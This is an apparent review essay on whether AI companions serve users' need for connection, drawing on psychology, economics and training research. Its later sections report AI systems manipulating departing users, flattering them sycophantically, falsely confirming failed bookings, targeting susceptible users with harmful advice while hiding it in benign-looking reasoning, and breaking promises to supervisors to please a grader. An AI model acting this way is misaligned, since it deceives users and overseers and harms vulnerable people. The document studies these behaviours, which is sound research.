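| Synergic satisfier | Meets one need and helps with others | Educational games, for leisure | A woman practises Spanish for fun and can then talk to her mother-in-law |

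Critics of AI companions usually have pseudo-satisfiers in mind. Max-Neef adds that a pseudo-satisfier may, in the medium term, remove the possibility of meeting the need. This is a causal claim, and his chapter offers lists of examples for it but no measurements. He lists commercial television among the inhibiting satisfiers and cultural television among the synergic ones, so the same device can fall into either category depending on what is on.

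Boltvinik (2024), in *On the contributions of Max-Neef et al.*, finds the typology suggestive but disputes many of its examples. Max-Neef lists exile as a violator, yet exile can protect people very effectively and is sometimes their only option. Max-Neef also lists the authoritarian classroom as inhibiting, which implies that it at least meets the need for understanding. Boltvinik thinks it doesn't and belongs with the pseudo-satisfiers. He also doubts that every item on the pseudo-satisfier list, which includes charity and fashion, prevents people from meeting the need.

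He also objects to the distinction between satisfiers and goods. It works when the satisfier is something people do, such as studying, which a book helps them with, but it fails for housing, which protects people without their doing anything. An assistant is similarly hard to classify. It is a good that supports a friendship when it helps someone write to a friend, but when the same person confides in it, it is supposed to be the relationship itself.

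Boltvinik's point about exile may be the most important one for AI companions. For someone who is housebound and has outlived their friends, a companion might have drawbacks and be second-best, yet still provide something real. Classifying a product requires knowing what the person would otherwise have had and what happened to them after using it.

### Social snacks and surrogates

Psychologists have tested whether things other than relationships can make people feel that they belong. In 2005 Wendi Gardner, Cynthia Pickett and Megan Knowles wrote about *social snacking*, which means using reminders of other people, such as a family photograph or an old letter from a friend, to get through a time without company. A *social surrogate*, such as a favourite television character, stands in for a relationship. The character doesn't know that the viewer exists, whereas the photograph is a reminder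 of somebody who loves its owner. An AI companion is closer to the character in this respect, although it can reply to the user.

The main paper on surrogates, *Social surrogacy* (Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg, 2009), reports four studies. The first was a survey of 701 undergraduates, according to the University at Buffalo. They tended to turn to favourite programmes when lonely, and felt less lonely while watching. In the second, the researchers aroused some participants' need to belong, and those participants spent longer writing about a favourite programme.

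The third study tested whether this helped. Participants had six minutes to write about a programme, and the researchers then measured self-esteem, mood and feelings of rejection. Writing about a favourite programme protected self-esteem and mood from a threat to a close relationship. There was only a trend for feelings of rejection, the measure closest to belonging, according to the neuroscience blog Neurocritic (2009). In the fourth study, thinking about favourite programmes made words related to rejection less active in people's minds.

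Neurocritic also pointed out that the participants in these experiments wrote about television rather than watching it. Describing a favourite programme for six minutes may cheer people up because they enjoy writing about something they love, whether or not it has characters in it. The survey did cover watching, but relied on students' own accounts of when they watch and how they feel. Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg called their evidence preliminary.

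In related work, Troisi and Gabriel reported in 2011 that comfort food can ease loneliness, at least in people who feel secure in their relationships, because it reminds them of the people who used to cook it for them. Ong, IJzerman and Leung repeated one of the experiments in 2015 with about 650 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore. They didn't find the effect overall, although the American results gave it some support.

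Even researchers who accept the surrogate findings describe them differently. A University at Buffalo summary describes an "illusion" that social needs are being met. Gabriel, Valenti and Young (2016), in *Social Surrogates, Social Motivations, and Everyday Activities*, argue that many apparently solitary activities fulfil the need for connection, often without people realising it. Murray and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Real World Rejections Motivate People to Seek Out Symbolic Social Bonds?*, also argue that one-sided bonds can satisfy this need to a considerable degree. They suggest that human brains evolved before screens existed and don't distinguish very well between people on television and people in the room.

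The disagreement is largely about what people need. A good enough character can give them a feeling of belonging, but however real it seems, it can't meet a need for someone who will notice when they are ill. In *Imaginary Friends*, Butler and Pickett (2009) compare a favourite show to a snack that takes the edge off hunger when there is no time for a meal. The comparison implies that television partly meets the need, because a snack does contain food. Some snacks are more nourishing than others, though, and the psychologist Elizabeth Dunn has likened chatbots to potato chips.

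Findings about television may not carry over to assistants. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, writes that companions, unlike celebrities, respond to the user, seem to understand, validate feelings and are always available. These features could make a companion a better substitute than a sitcom, or only make it seem better.

### When loneliness drives use

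A half-hour experiment can't show what happens to someone who spends years compensating for an unmet need. Pieters (2013), in *Bidirectional dynamics of materialism and loneliness*, followed more than 2,500 consumers over six years to see whether materialism and loneliness feed each other. Each contributed to the other, but loneliness contributed more to materialism than the reverse, even though shopping is popularly seen as a cause of isolation.

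The result also depended on why people valued possessions. Pieters distinguished three forms of materialism:

| Why people value possessions | Did loneliness increase it? | Effect on later loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| As a medicine for unhappiness | Yes | Increased it |
| As a measure of success | Yes | Increased it |
| For the fun of having and buying them | No | Decreased it |

The Dish's *The Loneliness Loop* (2014) describes the last group as simply loving to acquire things, as shopaholics do, which makes it surprising that they became less lonely. If two people buy the same bicycle, one because he loves bicycles and the other because he hopes it will cheer him up, only the second is in the loop. Similarly, someone who chats with an AI character because she enjoys inventing stories may be at less risk than someone who spends the same number of hours on it because she finds her evenings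 unbearable.

This was not an experiment, so other events could have changed both measures. For example, a divorce can make someone lonelier and also change what they hope to get from buying things. Another difficulty is statistical, because materialistic people may be lonelier throughout their lives, which wouldn't show that becoming more materialistic makes anyone lonelier. In a later study of 6,551 people (Tilburg University, 2023), Pieters and three colleagues used a method that separates lasting differences between people from changes within each person, and recommended it as more appropriate for such data. But that study was about life satisfaction, so it doesn't test the loneliness result.

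In *A two-process view of Facebook use and relatedness need-satisfaction*, Sheldon, Abad and Hinsch (2011) set out to explain why people who used Facebook more felt both more connected to others and more disconnected from them. The same person can feel both, since someone may have a lovely exchange with a cousin and still feel left out at work. Sheldon and colleagues propose that feeling disconnected drives people to Facebook, and that using it makes them feel connected.

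To test this, they had participants give up Facebook for 48 hours. Feelings of connection fell, as expected if Facebook had been supplying them. Feelings of disconnection didn't change on average, but participants who came to feel more disconnected used Facebook more in the 48 hours after the break. Changes in connection didn't predict later use. In a further study, participants set a goal of cutting down on Facebook, and those who felt more disconnected at the start were less successful.

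If Facebook had been relieving disconnection, people should have felt more disconnected without it, but they didn't. So Facebook seems to have given people something pleasant without removing the feeling that sent them there, which is somewhat like the gap between liking and wanting. But 48 hours is short, and feeling left out may take longer to develop. Facebook in 2011 was also better placed than a chatbot to relieve disconnection, because it put users in touch with real friends.

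Later research on Facebook also suggests that people's reasons for using it matter. *How Social Are Social Media?* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2017) reviews a study by Teppers and colleagues, in which adolescents who used Facebook to make up for poor social skills became lonelier, while those who used it to find new friends became less lonely. It also covers an experiment by Große Deters and Mehl, who asked 37 students to post more status updates than usual and 49 to carry on as normal. The students who posted more became less lonely because they felt more connected. Only 12 studies met the review's criteria, and just four of those were on loneliness, so these are early results.

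### Four questions to ask of any substitute

Together, these accounts suggest four questions that researchers can ask about a television series, a shopping habit or an AI companion.

1. *Does lack of the real thing drive use?* Researchers can check whether people use the product more after they become lonelier, as Pieters did with materialism, or make some participants feel rejected and see what they reach for. A correlation between loneliness and use at one moment is not enough, because use might also cause loneliness.
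2. *Does use relieve the feeling?* This calls for a measurement before and after, and a comparison group that does something else. Nearly anyone who feels terrible at nine o'clock will feel a little better by ten, with or without a chatbot.
3. *Does the relief last?* A measurement taken as the user closes the app can't show how they feel the next morning, or whether the hundredth session has achieved any more than the first. For companions, De Freitas describes the relief so far documented as acute rather than durable.
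4. *Does use reduce pursuit of the real thing?* Here the outcome is behaviour, such as calls made, invitations accepted and evenings spent with others. *The associations of use of social network sites with perceived social support and loneliness* sets out two rival hypotheses about social media, stimulation and displacement. In the economist's terms, they treat it as a complement to friendship and as a substitute for it.

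An assistant could displace people by making the user feel less need for company after a chat, or by making friends seem tiresome and unpredictable by comparison. De Freitas proposes that an AI companion could also do this by acting hurt or lonely, which draws on the user's wish to look after someone. A widow who spends her evenings comforting an AI character may have less care left for her neighbour, even if the character never makes her feel better. De Freitas considers the evidence on whether AI companions replace human contact unsettled.

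The answers need to be read together, because a chatbot user may seek less company either because their need for it has been met or because they have lost the desire while the need remains. Dinner and an appetite suppressant both stop someone looking for food, but the person who took the suppressant still needs to eat and will lose weight. If a user turns down an invitation, a single week's behaviour won't show which has happened. The difference should appear over months, in whether they still have people to confide in and whether they are doing well without the social evenings they gave up.

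## Models of why people choose what does not serve them

People can keep using a poor substitute even when they know it is one. If a company judges what people want by what they do, it will give them more of that substitute. Most explanations of why people do this come from research on drugs or social media, and they only partly fit AI assistants.

### A user in two minds

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host sees that the guest likes chips and refills the bowl, but the guest is hoping someone will take it away. In the paper's model, the operator of an online platform is in the host's position. The operator sincerely wants users to be happy but can observe only how long they stay.

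The user has a reflective side, which decides whether to visit at all, and an impulsive side, which reacts to whatever is on the screen. Posts or videos arrive one at a time, and four quantities determine what happens:

- *v̄* is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- *q*, or "span", is the probability after each item that the reflective side wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
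- *p*, or "moreishness", is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive side, which then moves on to the next item without consulting the reflective side.
- *W* is what the user could have gained elsewhere in the time that one item takes.

While the reflective side is interested, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. The impulsive side then keeps them there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs them W. This gives two totals:

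expected items seen: T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value to the user: S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S is negative, the reflective side anticipates this and stays away, so T drops to zero. The platform observes T but not S. The table uses invented numbers for illustration, with W set to 1 throughout.

| Version of the feed | v̄ | q | p | Items seen (T) | Net value (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
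| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More interesting | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Padded out | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Very moreish | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Slightly more moreish again | 3 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 (a visit would be worth −0.26) |

Three of these feeds hold the user for five items, so the platform can't tell them apart by session length. Yet one of them more than doubles the value of a visit, while another cuts it by three quarters. As the original feed becomes more moreish, use peaks at the point where a visit is worth nothing. Just beyond that point, the user quits altogether and deletes their account.

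Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging version can be worse for the user than the best available one for only two reasons. Either it is more moreish, meaning it makes people want to keep consuming, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item, like a series of ten videos that explains what one video could. Engagement is a good guide to what is best for the user if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything is about equally valuable.

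Moreish content isn't always bad, because it may also be more enjoyable. A platform can look for clues about whether its content is enjoyable or only moreish by surveying people after long sessions, or by inserting a break and seeing how many leave. If many do, their impulsive side was probably keeping them there.

This theory simplifies a good deal. It assumes that users know in advance roughly what a visit will be worth to them, and that using the platform never changes their tastes.

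### From feeds to conversations

A chatbot waits for the user to type, whereas a feed can play the next video automatically. That pause gives the user time to reflect, so moreishness may be weaker in a chat. An assistant can shorten the pause by ending each reply with a question or an offer to do more. However, general-purpose assistants are probably closer to the padded feed than to the moreish one, since they can give a long answer and three clarifying questions instead of one useful sentence.

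Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, applies a similar model to chatbots, in which a user's reflective side decides whether to start a conversation and their impulsive side decides how long it lasts. A long conversation may suit a student but not an engineer who needs a quick answer. A therapy chatbot that keeps affirming its user may hold their attention but delay their progress.

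Shirali asks what users must do to teach an engagement-optimised system what they really want. In a simple case, tempting replies keep a user engaged for 20 minutes and useful ones for five. She has to turn down tempting replies more than three times in four before the system gets more engagement by offering useful ones. She gives up some pleasure now, so this is worth doing only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali finds that even a small signal of disapproval, such as an extra click, makes the task much easier. Users of assistants can signal what they want even more simply, by asking for short answers or blunt advice. But they have to know what to ask for, and the person who most needs blunt advice may not want it.

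### Liking and wanting

In these models, the pull on the impulsive side stays the same however often someone gives in to it. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews a theory of how that pull could grow. The theory distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure of receiving a reward, from *wanting*, the pull towards it. Wanting depends on the brain's mesolimbic dopamine systems, but liking does not. In vulnerable people, drugs can make those systems more sensitive for a long time, so the person wants the drug more without liking it more.

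Wanting in this sense differs from a considered wish. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that it can be unconscious and need not be pleasant. A smoker may sincerely wish to quit and still crave cigarettes when he passes the shop where he used to buy them. The theory began with drugs, and Robinson and Berridge discuss its role in behavioural addictions only as a possibility. Applying it to chatbots would be a further step.

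To see whether pleasure and pull have separated, researchers need to measure both repeatedly in the same people. They can ask about pleasure straight after each session, and measure the pull between sessions by cravings, return visits or the effort people make to regain access. A growing pull with steady or falling pleasure would suggest that the two have separated. Suppose that in March Amira rates her chats with an AI companion 8 out of 10 for pleasure and opens the app three times a day. By June she rates them 5 and opens the app nine times a day.

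That would fit the theory, but it could also have harmless explanations. Amira may have started using the app for job applications, which are useful and dull. Or she may open it out of habit, without craving it. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in good friendships while attachment grows. In their four-week trial, they therefore asked people whether they felt understood by the AI, as well as how much they liked it and how sad they were when conversations ended.

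The distinction also matters for training, because a thumbs-up is closer to a measure of liking, while a return visit is closer to a measure of wanting. A company that tracked only return visits would count Amira's summer as a success.

### Habits that people would pay to break

Economists define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which use today increases use tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested for both in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app on participants' phones recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

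To test for habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. This group still spent 19 minutes a day less on the apps than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily limits that the phone would enforce. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks, which someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

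Allcott and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate is higher than the experiment's 22 minutes because the model adds the effect of habit, and it depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade. The effect also varies widely between people. In a later policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

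Cutting down raised wellbeing by only 0.09 SD in the paid group, mainly because people could concentrate better. Happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. So people can use something more than they would like without being much worse off.

The 31% figure is for social media in 2020, among volunteers whom the researchers guided through setting limits. It would be a mistake to apply it to assistants, which people often open to get a task done. The method is easier to apply, since researchers could offer companion users a similar limit and see who takes it. Allcott and colleagues also suggest a useful way to tell addictive features from merely engaging ones, which is to ask whether users would choose them in advance. Users might well choose better memory in a companion, but probably not messages urging them not to log off.

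### Products that people use and wish away

Even people with perfect self-control can end up using a product they would prefer didn't exist. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call such a product a trap if people feel pressure to use it because others do. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram, and told them their answers could lead to real payments.

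| Average among current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they would need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they would need if other participants were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants on campus to leave, themselves included | $24 | $6 |

Much of the value students get from both platforms, which looks large in the top row, comes from not being the only person who is absent. Among users who wished they could switch the platform off for everyone, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying. For comparison, only 5% of students would prefer a world without the Maps app.

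The results for TikTok are less clear than they look. In the questions about money, 60% of its users put a negative value on it, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. The gap may exist because a shared month off appeals to some people who would hate to lose TikTok for good.

This kind of trap is probably weaker for AI assistants, because people who don't use them don't miss out on what their friends are saying. But people may still feel that they have to keep up. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child, worth $60. Parents offered over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20% did. Some parents also read about an experiment in which students who had used AI scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative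 reasoning when they worked without it. These parents became more pessimistic about AI, and 57% preferred a world in which no students could use it, compared with 44% of parents who hadn't read about the experiment. But both groups offered about the same amount for the subscription.

That is a competition for school results, and we can learn little from it about comfort or company. Companions could still affect people who don't use them, for instance if their friends use them and stop going out. This is speculation, but *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, by Taitler and Ben-Porat, models a similar effect in which generative AI weakens sites such as Stack Overflow that rely on people answering one another's questions.

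### Who earns more from a longer conversation

The platform in Kleinberg's model is designed to serve its users but misjudges what they want. A real company's incentive to correct that mistake depends partly on how it makes money.

| Source of income | An extra hour of chat | A user who finishes quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Creates more places for advertisements | Sees fewer advertisements, though one about a purchase can be valuable |
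| Flat subscription | Adds computing costs and no direct income | Costs little to serve, and is profitable if they renew |
| Payment by use | Brings in more money | Brings in less, unless speed attracts more customers |

Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and each message costs the company one cent. A subscriber who sends 200 messages leaves the company with $18, and one who sends 1,500 leaves it with $5. The company's ideal customer gets what they need in a few messages and still thinks the subscription was worth $20. A flat subscription is therefore the only one of the three that directly rewards a company when users finish quickly. But people may renew because they are attached to a companion, not only because it is useful. And if the company sells a more expensive plan to people who reach a message limit, heavy use becomes profitable again.

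Charging by use gives companies the most direct incentive to prolong conversations. In Shirali's example, a company that charges for each call to its chatbot earns more from a long exchange, even when the engineer wanted a short one. A business can check its bill and switch to a cheaper supplier, but someone who buys a bundle of messages because a companion chatbot has just said something intriguing is less likely to compare prices. Charging for results would reward speed, but it is hard to tell when a company's product has relieved someone's loneliness.

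Advertising revenue depends on what a conversation is about as well as how long it lasts. A company may earn more from two minutes about mattresses than from two hours about a bereavement, where OpenAI's rules prohibit advertisements. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) models a company that chooses between putting an advertisement in an answer and leaving it out in the hope that the user will stay and eventually subscribe. The company does best to include the advertisement only when it earns more than the long-term value of leaving it out. Rivals push the company towards answers without advertisements, because annoyed users can leave. In simulations, heavy advertising brings in more money at first but loses the company users and subscriptions later.

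These results concern revenue, and in the model a user who stays benefits the company whatever their reason for staying. Competition may therefore protect people from irritating advertisements but not from an assistant they find hard to stop using.

### Whether users know best

Many economists would object to the whole approach. Under the principle of revealed preference, if people choose to spend their evenings with an assistant and would want money to give it up, that is evidence that it benefits them. By this measure, assistants do well. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum between $1 and $500. They estimate an average value of $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year across the country. The offers were hypothetical. Half of users would have accepted about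 $11, so a minority who value chatbots very highly account for most of the total.

The objection is also about autonomy. Users know things about their lives that no questionnaire covers, such as how bad their evenings used to be and which relatives are worth calling. A widower who prefers his AI companion to the local lunch club may be right that the club has little to offer him. Systems that learn from people's choices can also serve them well. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings benefited consumers substantially more than a list of bestsellers, though some consumers gained more than others.

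The reflective side isn't always right either. Someone who resolves to study Portuguese verbs every evening but watches comedies instead may have made a bad plan. In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume, but don't test, that the reflective side's preferences are the person's real ones.

One reply is that users themselves provide the evidence of conflict. Allcott's participants set their own limits, and Bursztyn's students would have paid to have TikTok removed from their campus. These choices conflict with the hours that people spend scrolling, and a company that counts only the hours ignores these choices. A high price for giving up a product doesn't prove that the product serves its users. TikTok's users wanted $55 to leave, and people who depend on a product may ask for more because they depend on it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out digital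 addiction.

This reply is a stronger case for helping people who want to cut down than for restricting everyone. About 42% of participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment did not want to change how much they used their phones, and other people's regrets are a poor reason to overrule them. Considered judgements can also overlook a deeper need, because people who no longer miss company may sincerely approve of evenings without it.

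## What training for engagement or approval does to an assistant

To isolate an objective's effect on an assistant, researchers need to compare versions that differ only in that objective. Companies rarely publish such comparisons. The clearest one for engagement comes from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

### Choosing replies that keep people talking

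*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai trained its chatbots for engagement. The team started with GPT-J, a small language model, and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then built a reward model from the app's own records of 50 million partial conversations. A reply counted as engaging if the user kept writing after it and not if the conversation ended there, so nobody had to rate the replies. Other versions learned from users pressing the button to get a different reply, or from star ratings.

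Each time, Chai had the chatbot write four candidate replies and showed the user only the highest-scoring one, without retraining the chatbot to score highly. This is a mild form of optimisation, since it can only pick from replies the chatbot might have written anyway.

The team randomly assigned users to the chatbot with or without a reward model. To measure retention, they followed groups of at least 10,000 new users for thirty days.

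| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10 in every 100 new users would normally have been active on day 30, a 30% increase would mean 13 were. Because Chai assigned users at random, the reward model very probably caused the increases.

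The table also shows that the reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least for retention, so these two measures of engagement don't always rise together. Perhaps people will answer a provocative message without wanting another one the next day, but the paper doesn't test this.

Approval was a poor guide to engagement on this app. Of the replies that users rated, 84% received the top score of four stars, which left the reward model little to learn from. Selecting for four-star replies lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. Filtering out the worst replies, by selecting for those with at least two stars, lengthened conversations by 8.7%.

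Irvine and colleagues did not measure wellbeing. They assumed that people talk longer to a chatbot they find captivating, so they treated length as a sign of enjoyment. But length also depends on things unrelated to a reply's content. For example, an extra second's delay shortened conversations by 3%. The experiment shows that selecting for engagement works, but not what the winning replies had in common. They may have been funnier or more flattering, or just ended with a question.

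### When the user says goodbye

Some companion apps prolong conversations by making them harder to end. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues examined how six popular companion apps responded to 1,200 farewells. About two in five replies used an emotional tactic to delay the user, such as making them feel guilty or hinting that they were about to miss something. The wellness app Flourish used none, so a companion app can evidently operate without these tactics.

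The team then ran experiments in which about 3,300 American adults got either a manipulative or a neutral reply to their goodbye. The manipulative replies led to up to 14 times more engagement after the goodbye. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the effect. This is a problem for Chai's way of labelling replies, because if someone says goodnight, reads "You're leaving already?" and sends back two irritated messages, those messages train the reward model to rate the question as engaging.

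The experiments show that such messages keep people in the chat, but they can't show why the apps produce them. A company might have trained its model to write them or asked for them in the companion's instructions, or the model might have learned them from romantic fiction. The tactics also made people more inclined to leave the app for good, so a company that optimised for retention over a year might remove messages that a company optimising for session length would keep.

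### Whether raters prefer agreement

The main worry about training for approval is that it produces sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), an early and influential study, found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested. For example, when a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's preference data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, then measured how well each feature predicted the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters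 also favoured truthful replies.

The reward model for Claude 2, trained partly on these data, showed the same mixture. The team used it to score different replies to 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained the mistake usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher in 45% of cases.

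Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly slanted its feedback towards what users said they liked and increasingly repeated their mistakes. But some forms of sycophancy decreased when the team used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from another model. Claude 2 was also already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

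Two papers from autumn 2026 suggest that earlier training contributed a lot. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. One test measures how often a model responding to requests for personal advice validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts the user's framing of the situation.

| Model | After learning to predict text | After imitating example replies | After preference training | Final version |
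|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Nearly all of the increase in sycophancy came when the models learned to imitate example replies. Across three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. But in a different test, of whether models abandon correct answers under pressure, all three did worst before they had seen any example replies.

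*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) examines raters' preferences, separating agreement with people who are right from agreement with people who are wrong. In three large datasets, raters preferred the more agreeable of two replies somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries. The gap was often largest when the user was right.

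The exceptions matter for personal advice. When users made mistaken claims about morality or their relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company can therefore get a more or less sycophantic reward model depending on whose preferences it collects and how.

These results are evidence against the simple explanation that people love flattery and training gives it to them, but they don't rule out approval training as a cause. Models often learn from example replies written by existing models, so a tendency to agree that one model learned from raters could pass to the next. The three open models also learned from fixed sets of comparisons, whereas a company with hundreds of millions of users can train on their reactions as they come in.

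### Training on users who are easy to please

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tried to find out what training on such reactions could do. They took a version of Llama 3 that had already had safety training and used other language models to play its users. They then repeatedly trained it towards replies that earned a thumbs-up and away from replies that earned a thumbs-down. They did this in four settings:

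- *Therapy-style chats.* Users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs. The model came to encourage them.
- *Booking a trip.* The booking system failed, but users couldn't see the error. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- *Advice.* Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as start smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
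- *Politics.* The model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme.

All the simulated users in these experiments rewarded bad replies, so it isn't very surprising that the model learned to give them. The team then changed the therapy chats so that only 2% of users, described as gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, would reward encouragement of harmful behaviour. The model learned to encourage such behaviour in these users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The result also held when the users' descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

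Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot, and 980 give a thumbs-up only to sound advice while the other 20 give one only to encouragement. A model gets 980 thumbs-ups if it gives everyone sound advice and 20 if it gives everyone encouragement. If it can tell the two groups apart, it gets all 1,000, so training favours using any clue that helps it do so.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect this. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful replies. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. But in the booking task, the trained model then replaced false confirmations with subtler attempts to discourage users from booking, such as asking whether they really wanted to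 visit New York in that weather.

The team also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user, so a company checking the reasoning for bad intent could easily be reassured.

The team compared the same model before and after training, so their work shows cause and effect within the simulation. It shows that a model can learn through training to pick out a small susceptible group if its members reliably reward harmful replies and reveal who they are in conversation. Nobody knows how many real users fit that description. Companies also combine users' reactions with other rewards, as Meta did with heart reactions, which should weaken the effect.

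### Pleasing the grader

Reinforcement learning may also make models more responsive to what their scoring system rewards, even when users or developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

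An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 24% when they described it as rewarding honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader against users on harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks.

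The contrast between the two sets of documents is a proper experiment, but the rise over training comes from a single run, and the grader was a program that scores code. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested, so it is still a guess that a model trained on people's approval would become similarly alert to what each person wants to hear.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

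OpenAI's GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of training on real users' approval going wrong. The update combined a reward based on users' ratings with better memory, fresher data and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a handful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the winner, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test. OpenAI says its other tests, including those of maths, coding and chat performance, also generally looked good. None of the tests that decided a release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

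People who tested HH by hand were less happy with it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user in over-the-top language, and employees told the reporters that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss this. OpenAI gives a milder account. It acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but says hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Either way, the company gave its quantitative results more weight than the testers' impressions.

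The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached everyone the next day. Users complained almost immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI later said the model had also had more serious effects, including fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

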